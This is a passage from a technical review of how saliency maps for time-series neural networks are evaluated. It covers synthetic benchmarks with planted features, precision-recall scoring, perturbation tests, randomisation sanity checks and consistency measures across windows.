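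Better generators would not remove every difficulty. Šimić and colleagues found that the best replacement depended on what a network had learned as well as on the data, and they warn that generators trained on the data may therefore still fail. For example, a generator trained on the same faulty recordings as the network that learned the workshop's hum would reproduce the hum in every stretch it filled in. The altered signals would look and sound realistic, but the network would go on reporting a fault whichever stretch the test replaced.

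## Synthetic data in which the right answer is known

Nobody can be sure that a real recording is free of something like the workshop's hum. With artificial signals, researchers choose what distinguishes the classes and where it appears. They generate a background, such as random noise, and add a planted feature, a pattern that alone determines the label. They then train a network until it classifies new signals accurately, compute a saliency map for each test signal, and compare the map with the location of the planted feature. This method doesn't require a cardiologist or replacement values, but it assumes that the network learned what the researchers intended.

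### Scoring a map against a planted feature

Suppose each signal has 200 time steps and the planted feature is a raised stretch of 30 steps, the same dimensions as in the 200-person experiment with random walks. A map "highlights" every step that scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie inside the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's steps that the map highlights.

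| What the map highlights | Steps highlighted | Inside the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the feature and a few steps beside it | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A wide band around the feature | 90 | 30 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Only the first three and last three steps of the feature | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Random steps (expected) | 30 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A lower threshold highlights more steps, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers often plot precision against recall for all of them and take the area under the curve, called AUC-PR. Random scores give an area of about 0.15 here, because the feature takes up 15% of the signal. Baer and colleagues rescale the area so that chance is 0 and a perfect map scores 1:

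$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the feature's share of the signal. With $p = 0.15$, an area of 0.66 becomes 0.60.

The map that highlights only the ends of the feature has a recall of 0.20, but it may be entirely faithful. A raised stretch begins and ends with a jump, and a network could recognise it from the jumps alone. The low recall could therefore mean either that the network uses only the jumps or that the attribution method missed most of the evidence.

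### Fifty channels and fifty moments

In 2020, Ismail and colleagues built the first large benchmark of this kind for signals with many channels. Each signal was a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps. To create two classes, they usually added 1 to certain values in one class and subtracted 1 from those values in the other. In some datasets, the changed values filled a box covering either more than 35% of the grid or less than 10%, and the box either stayed in the middle or moved from signal to signal. Other datasets imitated rare events, in which either most channels changed for a short time or a few channels changed for most of the recording. They combined these layouts with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets.

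The researchers trained an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention mechanism, a convolutional network for sequences (TCN), and a Transformer, which relates all time steps to one another. They applied ten attribution methods and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

Most combinations of network and attribution method failed to locate the planted values reliably, and many did little better than random scores. The architecture made more difference than the attribution method. Because the maps coloured nearly every channel at the important moments, their recall across channels was very high and their precision very low. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers treated the whole grid as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network, or when they strung all the values together into a single channel. They don't recommend either as a general solution, because the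 models often become less accurate, and they leave the mathematical cause of the problem open.

Their own remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores moments and channels separately. It first masks all channels at time $t$, computes the map $R$ again and adds up how much the map has changed:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} \big|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(\bar X)\big|$$

Here $X$ is the original signal, $\bar X$ is the masked signal, and the sum runs over every channel $i$ and time step $s$. Where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the procedure masks one channel at a time and measures the change in the same way. The final score for a channel at a given time step is the product of the two changes.

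For plain gradient maps of the TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. These scores are modest, since the box covers more than a third of the grid and random highlighting would be right that often. The method also takes a lot of computation, about 2,550 maps for a signal of this size, or 300 if only a tenth of the moments go on to the second step. Because it measures changes in the map rather than in the network's output, it can improve a usable map but can't fix one that doesn't depend on the network.

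The benchmark also provided early evidence that perturbation tests can be misleading. The researchers replaced highlighted values with new draws from the known background process to keep the altered signals realistic. Even so, the methods whose top-ranked values caused the steepest loss of accuracy when replaced mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

### Evidence that depends on time

A network can detect a shifted box by averaging, without using the order of the readings. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) criticised the 2020 datasets for this in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* and designed a harder task with six channels and 500 time steps. Two of the channels each contain a sine wave that lasts 100 steps, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold, so a network has to measure both waves.

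Turbé and colleagues also replaced random blocks of up to seven readings with noise in each training batch, covering as much as 80% of the signal. The network learned to cope with signals damaged this way, so a perturbation test that uses the same noise doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs. They scored the maps with such a test rather than by their overlap with the planted waves, because a network might need only part of a wave or use something outside it.

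On the synthetic data, Shapley value sampling scored highest for all three architectures, tied with GradientSHAP on the Transformer. It estimates Shapley values by adding the readings in random orders. A higher score means that removing the top-ranked readings lowers the output faster. On the Transformer, Shapley value sampling scored 0.943, compared with 0.407 for a random order. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values differently, scored 0.362, worse than random, probably because it had too few samples for 3,000 readings.

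The scores ranked readings more reliably than they measured how much each one contributed. A reading with a relevance of 0.1 usually mattered more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction. The results also apply only to networks trained on damaged signals. Such a network probably relies on more of the available evidence than one trained on intact signals, because any part of a damaged signal may be missing.

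*What about the Latent Space?* (2023) uses synthetic signals in which the difference between classes has no location in time. These signals are sums of sine waves, and the class depends on the frequency, phase or height of the strongest wave. For comparison, other signals contain a planted shape that covers a fifth of their length. The study found that maps from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and the attention weights of one network were not interpretable when the class depended on a property of the wave. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi had earlier called this a systematic failure in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* (2023).

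Much of the failure comes from the map's format. Rezaei and Liu note in *Explanation Space* (2024) that a dominant frequency is hard to show in the time domain. The frequency maps of Vielhaben and colleagues avoid this problem, but phase is harder to show. If two classes contain the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, a frequency map can highlight that frequency but can't show that the wave's timing mattered rather than its strength.

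Some of the networks had also learned too little for their maps to be a fair test. When the class depended on phase, the LSTM was right 52% of the time, close to guessing. The plain convolutional network reached 96% on phase but only 62% on the planted shapes, so its map could miss a shape because the network had not learned to detect it.

*What about the Latent Space?* recommends counterfactual explanations when heatmaps are unreadable. A counterfactual is a similar signal that the network assigns to the other class. In the paper's examples, drawing it together with the original signal made the difference in phase or height visible.

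### When the location and the perturbation score disagree

In June 2025, Baer and colleagues checked whether perturbation scores agree with known feature locations. They planted a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a ramp at a random place in 150 steps of noise. Both classes contained the same kind of feature, but in class 1 it was either twice as high as in class 0 or twice as long (60 steps instead of 30). The four features and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

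They trained two convolutional networks on each dataset, a ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained the networks' predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. For the perturbation test, they calculated the degradation score by replacing readings one at a time with zero or noise until they had replaced as many as the feature contained.

The two tests mostly gave opposite results for which class had the better maps. Class 1's maps scored better against the known locations in seven of the eight datasets, while class 0's scored better on the perturbation test in six. Average rank correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

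The level-shift datasets were an exception, with low scores on both tests. Baer and colleagues think the attribution methods highlighted the points where the level changes and not the stretch between them. Such a map covers little of the planted window, and deleting readings one by one has little effect on the output. The researchers don't explain the reversal in the other datasets.

They conclude that perturbation scores cannot replace a check of the location. But checking the location doesn't show what the network uses, since it may rely on something else. Baer and colleagues take the gap in location scores as a sign that the methods work better for one class. It could also mean that the networks used a larger part of the feature in that class, and that the maps showed this correctly.

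### What an accurate network has to use

If the background contains no information about the class, a network that classifies new signals accurately must be using at least some of what the planting changed, but not necessarily all of it.

In the 2020 benchmark, a network may need only a few of the values in a large box to identify the class. When the background is random noise, each planted value has an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $n$ such values identifies the class with accuracy $\Phi(\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 95.8% for three values and 99.9% for ten. A large box contains at least 875 values, so a network could pass the 95% threshold with three of them. A faithful map of a network that used ten would have a recall of about 1%. Real networks probably use many more, but their accuracy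 doesn't show how many.

Planting can also change readings outside the planted region. Baer and colleagues standardised their signals by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they did this for each signal separately, raising one stretch also lowered the rest of the signal. For a shift of 2, the background's average falls from 0 to about −0.31 when the stretch is 30 steps long and −0.57 when it is 60. A network could then tell the classes apart well over 90% of the time from the background alone, and a map that correctly highlighted the background would score below chance. This may have contributed to the low scores for level shifts.

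The results also show that higher accuracy does not always come with a better match between the saliency map and the planted feature. The table gives the rescaled location scores for class 0 and class 1.

| Difference between the classes | Network | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a pulse | InceptionTime | 72.3% | 0.574 / 0.750 | 0.264 / 0.572 | 0.427 / 0.599 |
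| Height of a pulse | ResNet | 90.0% | 0.235 / 0.313 | 0.188 / 0.284 | 0.151 / 0.270 |
| Length of a level shift | InceptionTime | 100% | 0.033 / −0.002 | 0.147 / −0.101 | 0.025 / −0.183 |

InceptionTime on the pulse data was the least accurate network in the study, yet it had some of the best-placed maps. It may have found the pulses but misjudged their height, in which case its maps would highlight the right place even when it chose the wrong class. On level shifts, the same architecture made no errors, but its maps matched the planted window only about as well as random scores, or worse.

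### A planted decoy

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (July 2026), Zheng, Cheng and colleagues use a forecasting benchmark to test what happens when a model has a choice of evidence. They generated signals with four channels, and the model predicts the next 24 readings from the previous 96. Every channel has a repeating cycle and an irrelevant background wave. About half of the channels also contain an event that changes the future readings, either a 6-step pulse or a 24-step ramp. A third version adds a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the channel. This decoy helps to predict the future readings, but less than the pulse does, and the answer key omits it.

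The model, IB-Forecast, selects a small part of the input and forecasts from that part, together with each channel's average, spread and usual cycle. The selection is the explanation. If the average, spread and cycle are held fixed, readings outside the selection cannot affect the forecast. The "information bottleneck" is a training penalty that discourages the model from letting through more of the input than it needs.

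The scores below estimate how often a reading inside the planted event ranks above one outside it, so random ranking would score 0.5. PatchDecomp is a separate forecasting model that adds up the contributions from each stretch of input. The other methods explain IB-Forecast.

| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own selection | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
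| PatchDecomp's own contributions | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Plain gradient | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |

IB-Forecast leads in all three columns, but it is less precise than occlusion on pulses because it also selects readings around each event. Every method scores low on ramps. Zheng and colleagues explain that the future depends only on how far the ramp rises, so a model needs less evidence than the answer key includes. In principle, the two ends of the ramp would be enough.

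The decoy results depend on the strength of the penalty. At 0.1, the setting used in the table, the model mostly ignored the decoy. At 0.02 it selected the decoy, and its score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, far below chance. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that the penalty controls whether the model uses misleading inputs. The result also contradicts the assumption that a model will rely on the features planted in the data. At both settings, the selection shows which readings could reach the forecast, so the explanation was no less faithful at 0.02. It scored badly because the model had learned to use the decoy instead of the planted features.

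Zheng and colleagues say PatchDecomp scored lower on the decoy test for a similar reason, since it also uses the decoy. On the plain pulse test, PatchDecomp had about half of IB-Forecast's squared error (0.16 against 0.30), so here too the more accurate model matched the answer key less well. The researchers set the penalty to 0.02 on nearly all of their real datasets, but the same value may have a different effect on other data.

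### Defining importance by removing a wing

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, try to avoid the assumption. They distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, and measure the second kind. In their September 2026 framework, the importance of a part $S_j$ of the input is the change in output when it is removed:

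$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The researchers make their time series from computer-drawn birds with separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. They reduce each bird to a silhouette, follow its outline and record the distance from each point on the outline to the bird's centre, which gives a curve of up to 1,251 readings. To remove the wings from a curve, they delete them from the picture and compute the curve again. The program can draw what lies behind the wings, so nobody has to invent replacement readings. The original picture set also included birds with missing parts for training.

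The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because they measure what influences the model whether or not its answer is right. But such a weak classifier would be a serious problem for a test based on planted locations.

Five explanation methods were compared with the measured importances using two scores. The similarity score measures how much two maps overlap, and a score of 1 means they are identical. The ranking score measures how well a method separates important readings from randomly chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

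| Method | Similarity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

RISE covers random stretches of the signal and records how the output changes. This resembles removing a body part, so RISE may have the same advantage as occlusion in the machine-sound study. KernelSHAP treats every reading as a separate feature. The researchers suspect that this and a small set of reference signals explain its poor result.

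Like a deletion curve, the definition can miss evidence that occurs more than once. If the classifier can recognise a bird by its wings or its tail alone, both get an importance of zero, because the framework removes only one part at a time. Another problem is specific to outlines. Removing the wings usually changes the outline's length, which can shift later readings along the curve. The researchers keep the centre fixed to make the curves comparable, but this does not prevent the shift, so some of the change in output may come from the shift rather than the missing wings.

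### From artificial bumps to real sensors

Turbé and colleagues provide the best evidence that results from artificial data carry over to real data. They ran the same test on artificial sine waves, the FordA engine recordings and electrocardiograms. For the LSTM, all six attribution methods ranked in the same order on FordA as on the artificial signals. For all three architectures, rank correlations calculated from their published scores are at least 0.8 between the artificial data and either real dataset. Some of this agreement arises because KernelSHAP came last in all nine combinations of network and dataset.

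The sizes of the scores carried over less well. For the Transformer, GradientSHAP scored 0.943 on the artificial signals (random order scored 0.407) but only 0.382 on FordA (random order scored 0.248). The agreement also covers only perturbation scores. Because the correct locations in FordA are unknown, the study can't show whether a method that finds planted features also finds the real evidence.

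There are reasons to doubt that it would. Most planted features occur once, in an unrelated background. A cracked bearing produces 19 impacts in a quarter-second, and the rest of the machine responds to each one. A network trained on real recordings can therefore use many more sources of evidence, including some that nobody knows about. *What about the Latent Space?* also tested its methods on real bearing recordings, which its three selected networks classified with 98.2 to 99.9% accuracy. However, those recordings had no planted location to compare the maps with.

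In Turbé and colleagues' study of heart recordings, for example, Shapley maps indicated that a network trained to detect right bundle branch block relied almost entirely on a single lead, although cardiologists also use signs in other leads. If the maps are correct, scoring them against an answer key that marked every textbook sign would have lowered their score even though they were faithful to the network. The researchers could have checked whether the network relied on that lead by replacing the other leads with those of healthy patients.

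A saliency method's failure on artificial data is easier to interpret than its success, provided the researchers have confirmed that the network uses the planted feature. To check this, they can regenerate the planted region from the background process while leaving the rest of the series unchanged, then regenerate the rest while keeping the planted region. If the network's output depends only on that region and the map still highlights something else, the map is wrong. A success shows only that the method worked for one kind of feature in one kind of background.

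Adding a feature to real recordings, as Vielhaben and colleagues did with noise in spoken digits, makes the background more realistic. But the researcher chooses how strong the noise is, so a method that finds it could still miss a fainter, accidentally recorded hum.

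## Testing whether heatmaps depend on the model and stay stable

If a saliency map stays the same after researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, it does not show what the network learned. Researchers can reject such a map without a cardiologist's judgment or a planted feature. They can also change the class or the signal and check whether the map responds as an explanation should. Most of these tests work on any recording, including vibration signals where nobody knows which parts contain the evidence.

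### Six measures

In a 2022 preprint, Löffler and colleagues adapted six measures to time series. Only localisation needs something like an answer key, namely recordings in which someone has labelled the relevant segments.

| Measure | What it computes | What a bad score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity | Similarity between the original map and the maps after randomising the network's layers | The map hardly depends on what the network learned |
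| Faithfulness | The network's output after average values replace the highest-ranked readings | The network does not rely much on those readings |
| Sensitivity to class | Similarity between the maps for the most likely and the least likely class | The map looks the same whichever class it explains |
| Robustness | The largest change in the map under slight noise in the signal | The map changes although the signal barely does |
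| Stability within a class | Average distance between the maps of recordings in one class | The method marks different features in similar recordings |
| Localisation | How much of a labelled segment the map highlights | The network uses something outside the segment, or the label is wrong |

The sanity score puts a number on the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for photographs. For $N$ recordings and a network with $L$ layers, it is

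$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(M(X),\, M_i(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the map from the trained network, and $M_i(X)$ is the map after the layers from the output back to layer $i$ have been randomised. SSIM is the structural similarity index, which compares two maps patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. A method whose maps never change therefore scores −1.

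Two perturbation tests measure faithfulness. "Temporal importance" replaces individual readings, up to 20% of the signal, while "temporal sequence" replaces a stretch of readings around the top-ranked one.

For a network with two classes, the sensitivity score depends on which output the method explains. If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The two gradient maps are then exact opposites and get the best possible score, regardless of what the network has learned.

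The robustness score depends on the scale of the map. Unless researchers first bring all maps to the same scale, multiplying every value in a method's maps by ten makes the method look ten times less robust, although its heatmaps look the same.

Stability within a class is measured with dynamic time warping, a distance measure that stretches and compresses time to align two maps. Two maps count as similar if they mark the same features in the same order, even at different moments. Löffler and colleagues warn that some datasets, such as the FordA engine recordings, may not have features in a stable order. In that case, differences between maps don't indicate a fault.

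### No method did well on everything

Löffler and colleagues ran 729 experiments with nine attribution methods. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on six public datasets, and two other networks to label every moment in recordings from an electric screwdriver. No method scored well on all the measures, and the measures hardly correlated with one another. The 2025 journal version, which uses five measures and adds a case study on tool use, also found no method that was consistently best.

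Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP had high sanity scores on all datasets. Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and LRP often gave maps that changed little when the researchers randomised the network. The LRP result is odd because, with the tiny stabilising constant they used, LRP-ε should nearly equal gradient × input in a simple ReLU network. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also multiplies by the input, yet it passed. The difference may come from how the software handles particular layers.

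Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to class, and it scored above average on temporal importance but comparatively low on temporal sequence. It located the labelled segments in the screwdriver recordings almost perfectly. But the localisation score measures only recall, the share of the segment that the map highlights and the network classifies correctly. A map that coloured every reading equally would get the top score wherever the network classified correctly, so Grad-CAM's broad, smooth maps may have had an advantage. The maps generally highlighted the middle of the segments more than the ends, and Löffler and colleagues suspect that the labellers made the segments too long.

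Löffler and colleagues also scored maps of random numbers for one convolutional network on FordB, the noisier engine recordings. These maps did well on sanity and reached 0.57 on temporal importance. They take this as a hint that the faithfulness scores of the real methods are not entirely reliable. Their published formula cannot produce a positive number, so they must have rescaled the scores, and 0.57 does not translate directly into a drop in the network's output.

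They leave the cause to future work. The network may react to the jumps that scattered replacements create, wherever those jumps occur. It was also right only about 79% of the time on this dataset, so its decisions may have been easy to change.

### Why random numbers pass the sanity test

The good sanity score of random maps has a simpler explanation, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, derive from the similarity index itself. For two patches $a$ and $b$, the index is

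$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_a m_b}{k_1 + m_a^2 + m_b^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{ab}}{k_2 + v_a + v_b}$$

where $m$ is the average score in a patch, $v$ the variance, $c_{ab}$ the covariance between the patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ small constants. Two sets of unrelated random numbers have an average covariance of zero. If both variances are 0.02 and $k_2$ is 0.0009, a common choice for scores between 0 and 1, the factor on the right is then 0.0009/0.0409, or about 0.02. For patches with a correlation of one half, it would be about 0.51.

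Noise in a map therefore lowers the similarity just as dependence on the weights does, so low similarity does not show which one is responsible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may explain some of the plain gradient's good sanity score.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs, both tested on images. One cancels much of the noise in each map by averaging it over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before the comparison. With this change, gradient-based methods did worse, and the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

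The other repair doesn't compare the two maps reading by reading. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread over many bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy between the trained network's map $e$ and the map $\hat e$ from a fully randomised network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Suppose a map has 90% of its readings in the lowest of ten bins and 10% in the highest, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the randomised network's scores are spread evenly over all ten bins, the entropy is 2.30, and $q$ is about 6. A map of random numbers has roughly the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero and no longer ranks highest.

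This version may suit vibration signals less well. When the evidence is spread through a whole recording, even a faithful map may have scores in many bins, so its entropy cannot rise much further.

### When a good method fails

Binder and colleagues found that, on 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods on the randomisation test. But when the researchers replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies, the network's output fell much faster for Guided Backpropagation and those LRP variants. Noise explains part of the disagreement between the two tests. The rest comes from randomising the layers from the output down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test.

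Suppose the lower layers of a network respond strongly to the knocks in a motor recording and weakly to everything else. Once the layer above has been randomized, it adds up these responses with random weights. Consider two groups with the same number of responses, where those in one group are ten times as strong. If the strong group's weighted sum is positive, the weak group's sum exceeds it in only about 3% of cases, according to a theorem in the paper. The knocks still dominate the output, so a faithful map should keep highlighting them.

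Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs changed little, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

Both objections apply to the sanity scores of Löffler and colleagues, who also randomised from the output down and used skip connections in one of their two classification networks. LRP's low score is a reason to suspect that its maps ignore the network, but doesn't prove it. Binder and colleagues advise using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues recommend starting the randomisation from the input, or randomising all layers before comparing maps.

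Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome also depends on the data. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, even if the attribution method works perfectly. To test this, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On this task, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

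Yona and Greenfeld also put photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both. They present example maps as evidence, so readers have to judge the difference by eye.

A recording of a single heartbeat is much like the lone digit because the QRS complex is usually the only thing that stands out. A random network may therefore respond to the QRS complex about as strongly as a trained one does. An engine recording has no such feature, so the same method could pass the test there.

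Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation met it on their tasks. Löffler and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and keep sanity as one of six measures. The requirement is still useful as a minimum, because an edge detector or a plain copy of the signal would fail it on any dataset.

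### The same reading in two windows

Monitoring software usually cuts a long recording into overlapping windows, so a knock near the end of one window may appear near the start of the next. An engineer would expect the knock to get a similar saliency score in both. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether it does.

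The linear model from the first section shows how the scores can differ. Its weights were 2.0, 0.3, −1.5 and 1.0, and its window contained the readings 0.1, 5.0, −0.2 and 0.4. When the window moves forward one step, 0.1 drops out and the other three readings move to positions with different weights. The table gives their gradient × input scores.

| Reading | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
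| 5.0 | 0.3 × 5.0 = 1.5 | 2.0 × 5.0 = 10.0 |
| −0.2 | −1.5 × −0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4 | −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6 |

The peak's score rises while the scores of the other two readings fall. Balestra and colleagues call two maps inconsistent when the score of one reading that appears in both rises and the score of another falls. But both maps correctly show what the model computes. They are inconsistent because the model weights a reading by its position in the window.

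Their definition is also strict. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in one window and 0.6 and 0.3 in the next would count as inconsistent, even though the order is the same. In the experiments, they therefore compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the three readings above, τ is one third, because two of the three pairs keep their order.

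To simulate a moving window, the researchers placed each recording at the start, in the middle or at the end of a larger grid and filled the rest with noise. They trained three kinds of network on five datasets and applied three attribution methods to the networks. The table shows some results for the Wine dataset. The last column gives the share of the real recording that the map ranked highly. The recording took up 15% of the grid.

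| Network and method | Agreement between positions (τ) | Share of the recording found |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.92 | 24–25% |
| TCN, integrated gradients | 0.05 | 29–30% |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.11 | 39% |
| Transformer, feature ablation | −0.11 | 95–96% |

The LSTM's maps agreed so well because they gave most of the importance to the latest moments, wherever the recording was. They were the most consistent maps but highlighted the least of the recording, so consistency alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a map. Feature ablation on the Transformer highlighted nearly the whole recording, but its ranking of the readings changed almost completely when the recording's position changed.

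Balestra and colleagues also moved the recording to a different channel, which should have moved the heatmap's colour with it and changed nothing else. The rankings changed considerably for the TCN and the Transformer. But the researchers trained new networks for this comparison, and separately trained networks may use different readings.

A change in the map is a fault only if the network's reasoning stayed the same. The robustness score of Löffler and colleagues doesn't check whether the noise also changed the network's output. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, include the output in their measure. They alter the highest-ranked readings and combine four quantities: whether the predicted class changes, how far the probabilities shift, how much the map changes, and how closely the altered signal still resembles the original. Despite the measure's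 name, a method scores better if its map changes after the alteration, because a different decision should have a different explanation. A map of random numbers would also do well on this part of the measure, since newly drawn numbers don't resemble the old ones.

### A current use on electrocardiogram images

*X-Beat* (Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore, 2026) applied a randomisation test to images of electrocardiograms. The dataset had 928 images in four classes, including normal heartbeats and heart attacks. The best network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, classified 91.9% of the test images correctly.

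They compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of a ResNet-50 with random weights and found an average correlation of −0.038. For the brightest 20% of each map, the shared area divided by the combined area was 0.139. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.04/0.36, or 0.11, so the maps overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. Every layer of the comparison network was random, so the objection about intact lower layers doesn't apply.

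Tahsin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the learned weights shaped the maps. But much of that learning came from photographs, because they adjusted no more than the last 35% of the network's parameters to electrocardiograms. It would be more informative to compare the final maps with those from the pretrained network before this adjustment. If the two sets were similar, the highlighting would depend little on what the network had learned about hearts. Yona and Greenfeld included a pretrained network in their test with pairs of photographs.

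Another of their tests had a more worrying result. Masking the borders of the image lowered the network's confidence by 0.559 on average, nearly as much as masking the centre (0.599). The borders may contain part of the trace, or the network may react to the masks themselves, but it may also rely on the layout of the page. The randomisation test could not have revealed this, because a trained network that relied on the layout would pass just as easily. The paper also reports 15 wrong predictions in one place and 27 in another, so the additional tests may have used a different version of the network.

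### Rejecting a map without being able to confirm one

A faithful map should do well on these measures, but a map that explains nothing can also do well on some of them. A map of random numbers, drawn anew each time, passes the sanity test. A map that always colours the same readings gets the best possible scores for robustness and stability within a class. Using several measures together reveals both failures, because the random map is unstable and the fixed map does not depend on the network.

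Subtler errors can go undetected even when the measures are combined. Suppose a method computed a perfect map and then moved every score nine readings to the right. Its maps would still change with the weights and the class, change little with noise and look alike within a class, so its scores on those four measures would stay almost the same. In the experiment with random walks, a shift of this size brought people's predictions close to chance. Of the six measures, only faithfulness, which depends on the replacement values, and localisation, which depends on the labelled segments, could reveal the error.

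Löffler and colleagues recommend settling the network's training first, because it affects the scores. On FordA, networks trained with different methods against overfitting were almost equally accurate, yet their faithfulness scores differed strongly. The tests then follow in this order:

1. Check faithfulness and sanity, and discard methods that do badly on either. If it is unclear whether the evidence lies in single readings or in stretches, use temporal importance.
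2. Check sensitivity to class and robustness. A map that changes under slight noise counts against the method only if the network's own predictions are stable.
3. Look at stability within a class and localisation last, since an unfaithful map can be stable and well placed.

Löffler and colleagues demonstrate this on the FordB network for which they had scored random maps. Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and LRP fail the sanity test, and KernelSHAP scores poorly on faithfulness. Integrated gradients passes both tests, but its heatmaps differ too little between classes. The researchers keep the plain gradient and LIME, although both had low robustness on average across the study. They say that even the methods with the best scores need further tests, because the random maps scored so well on faithfulness here.
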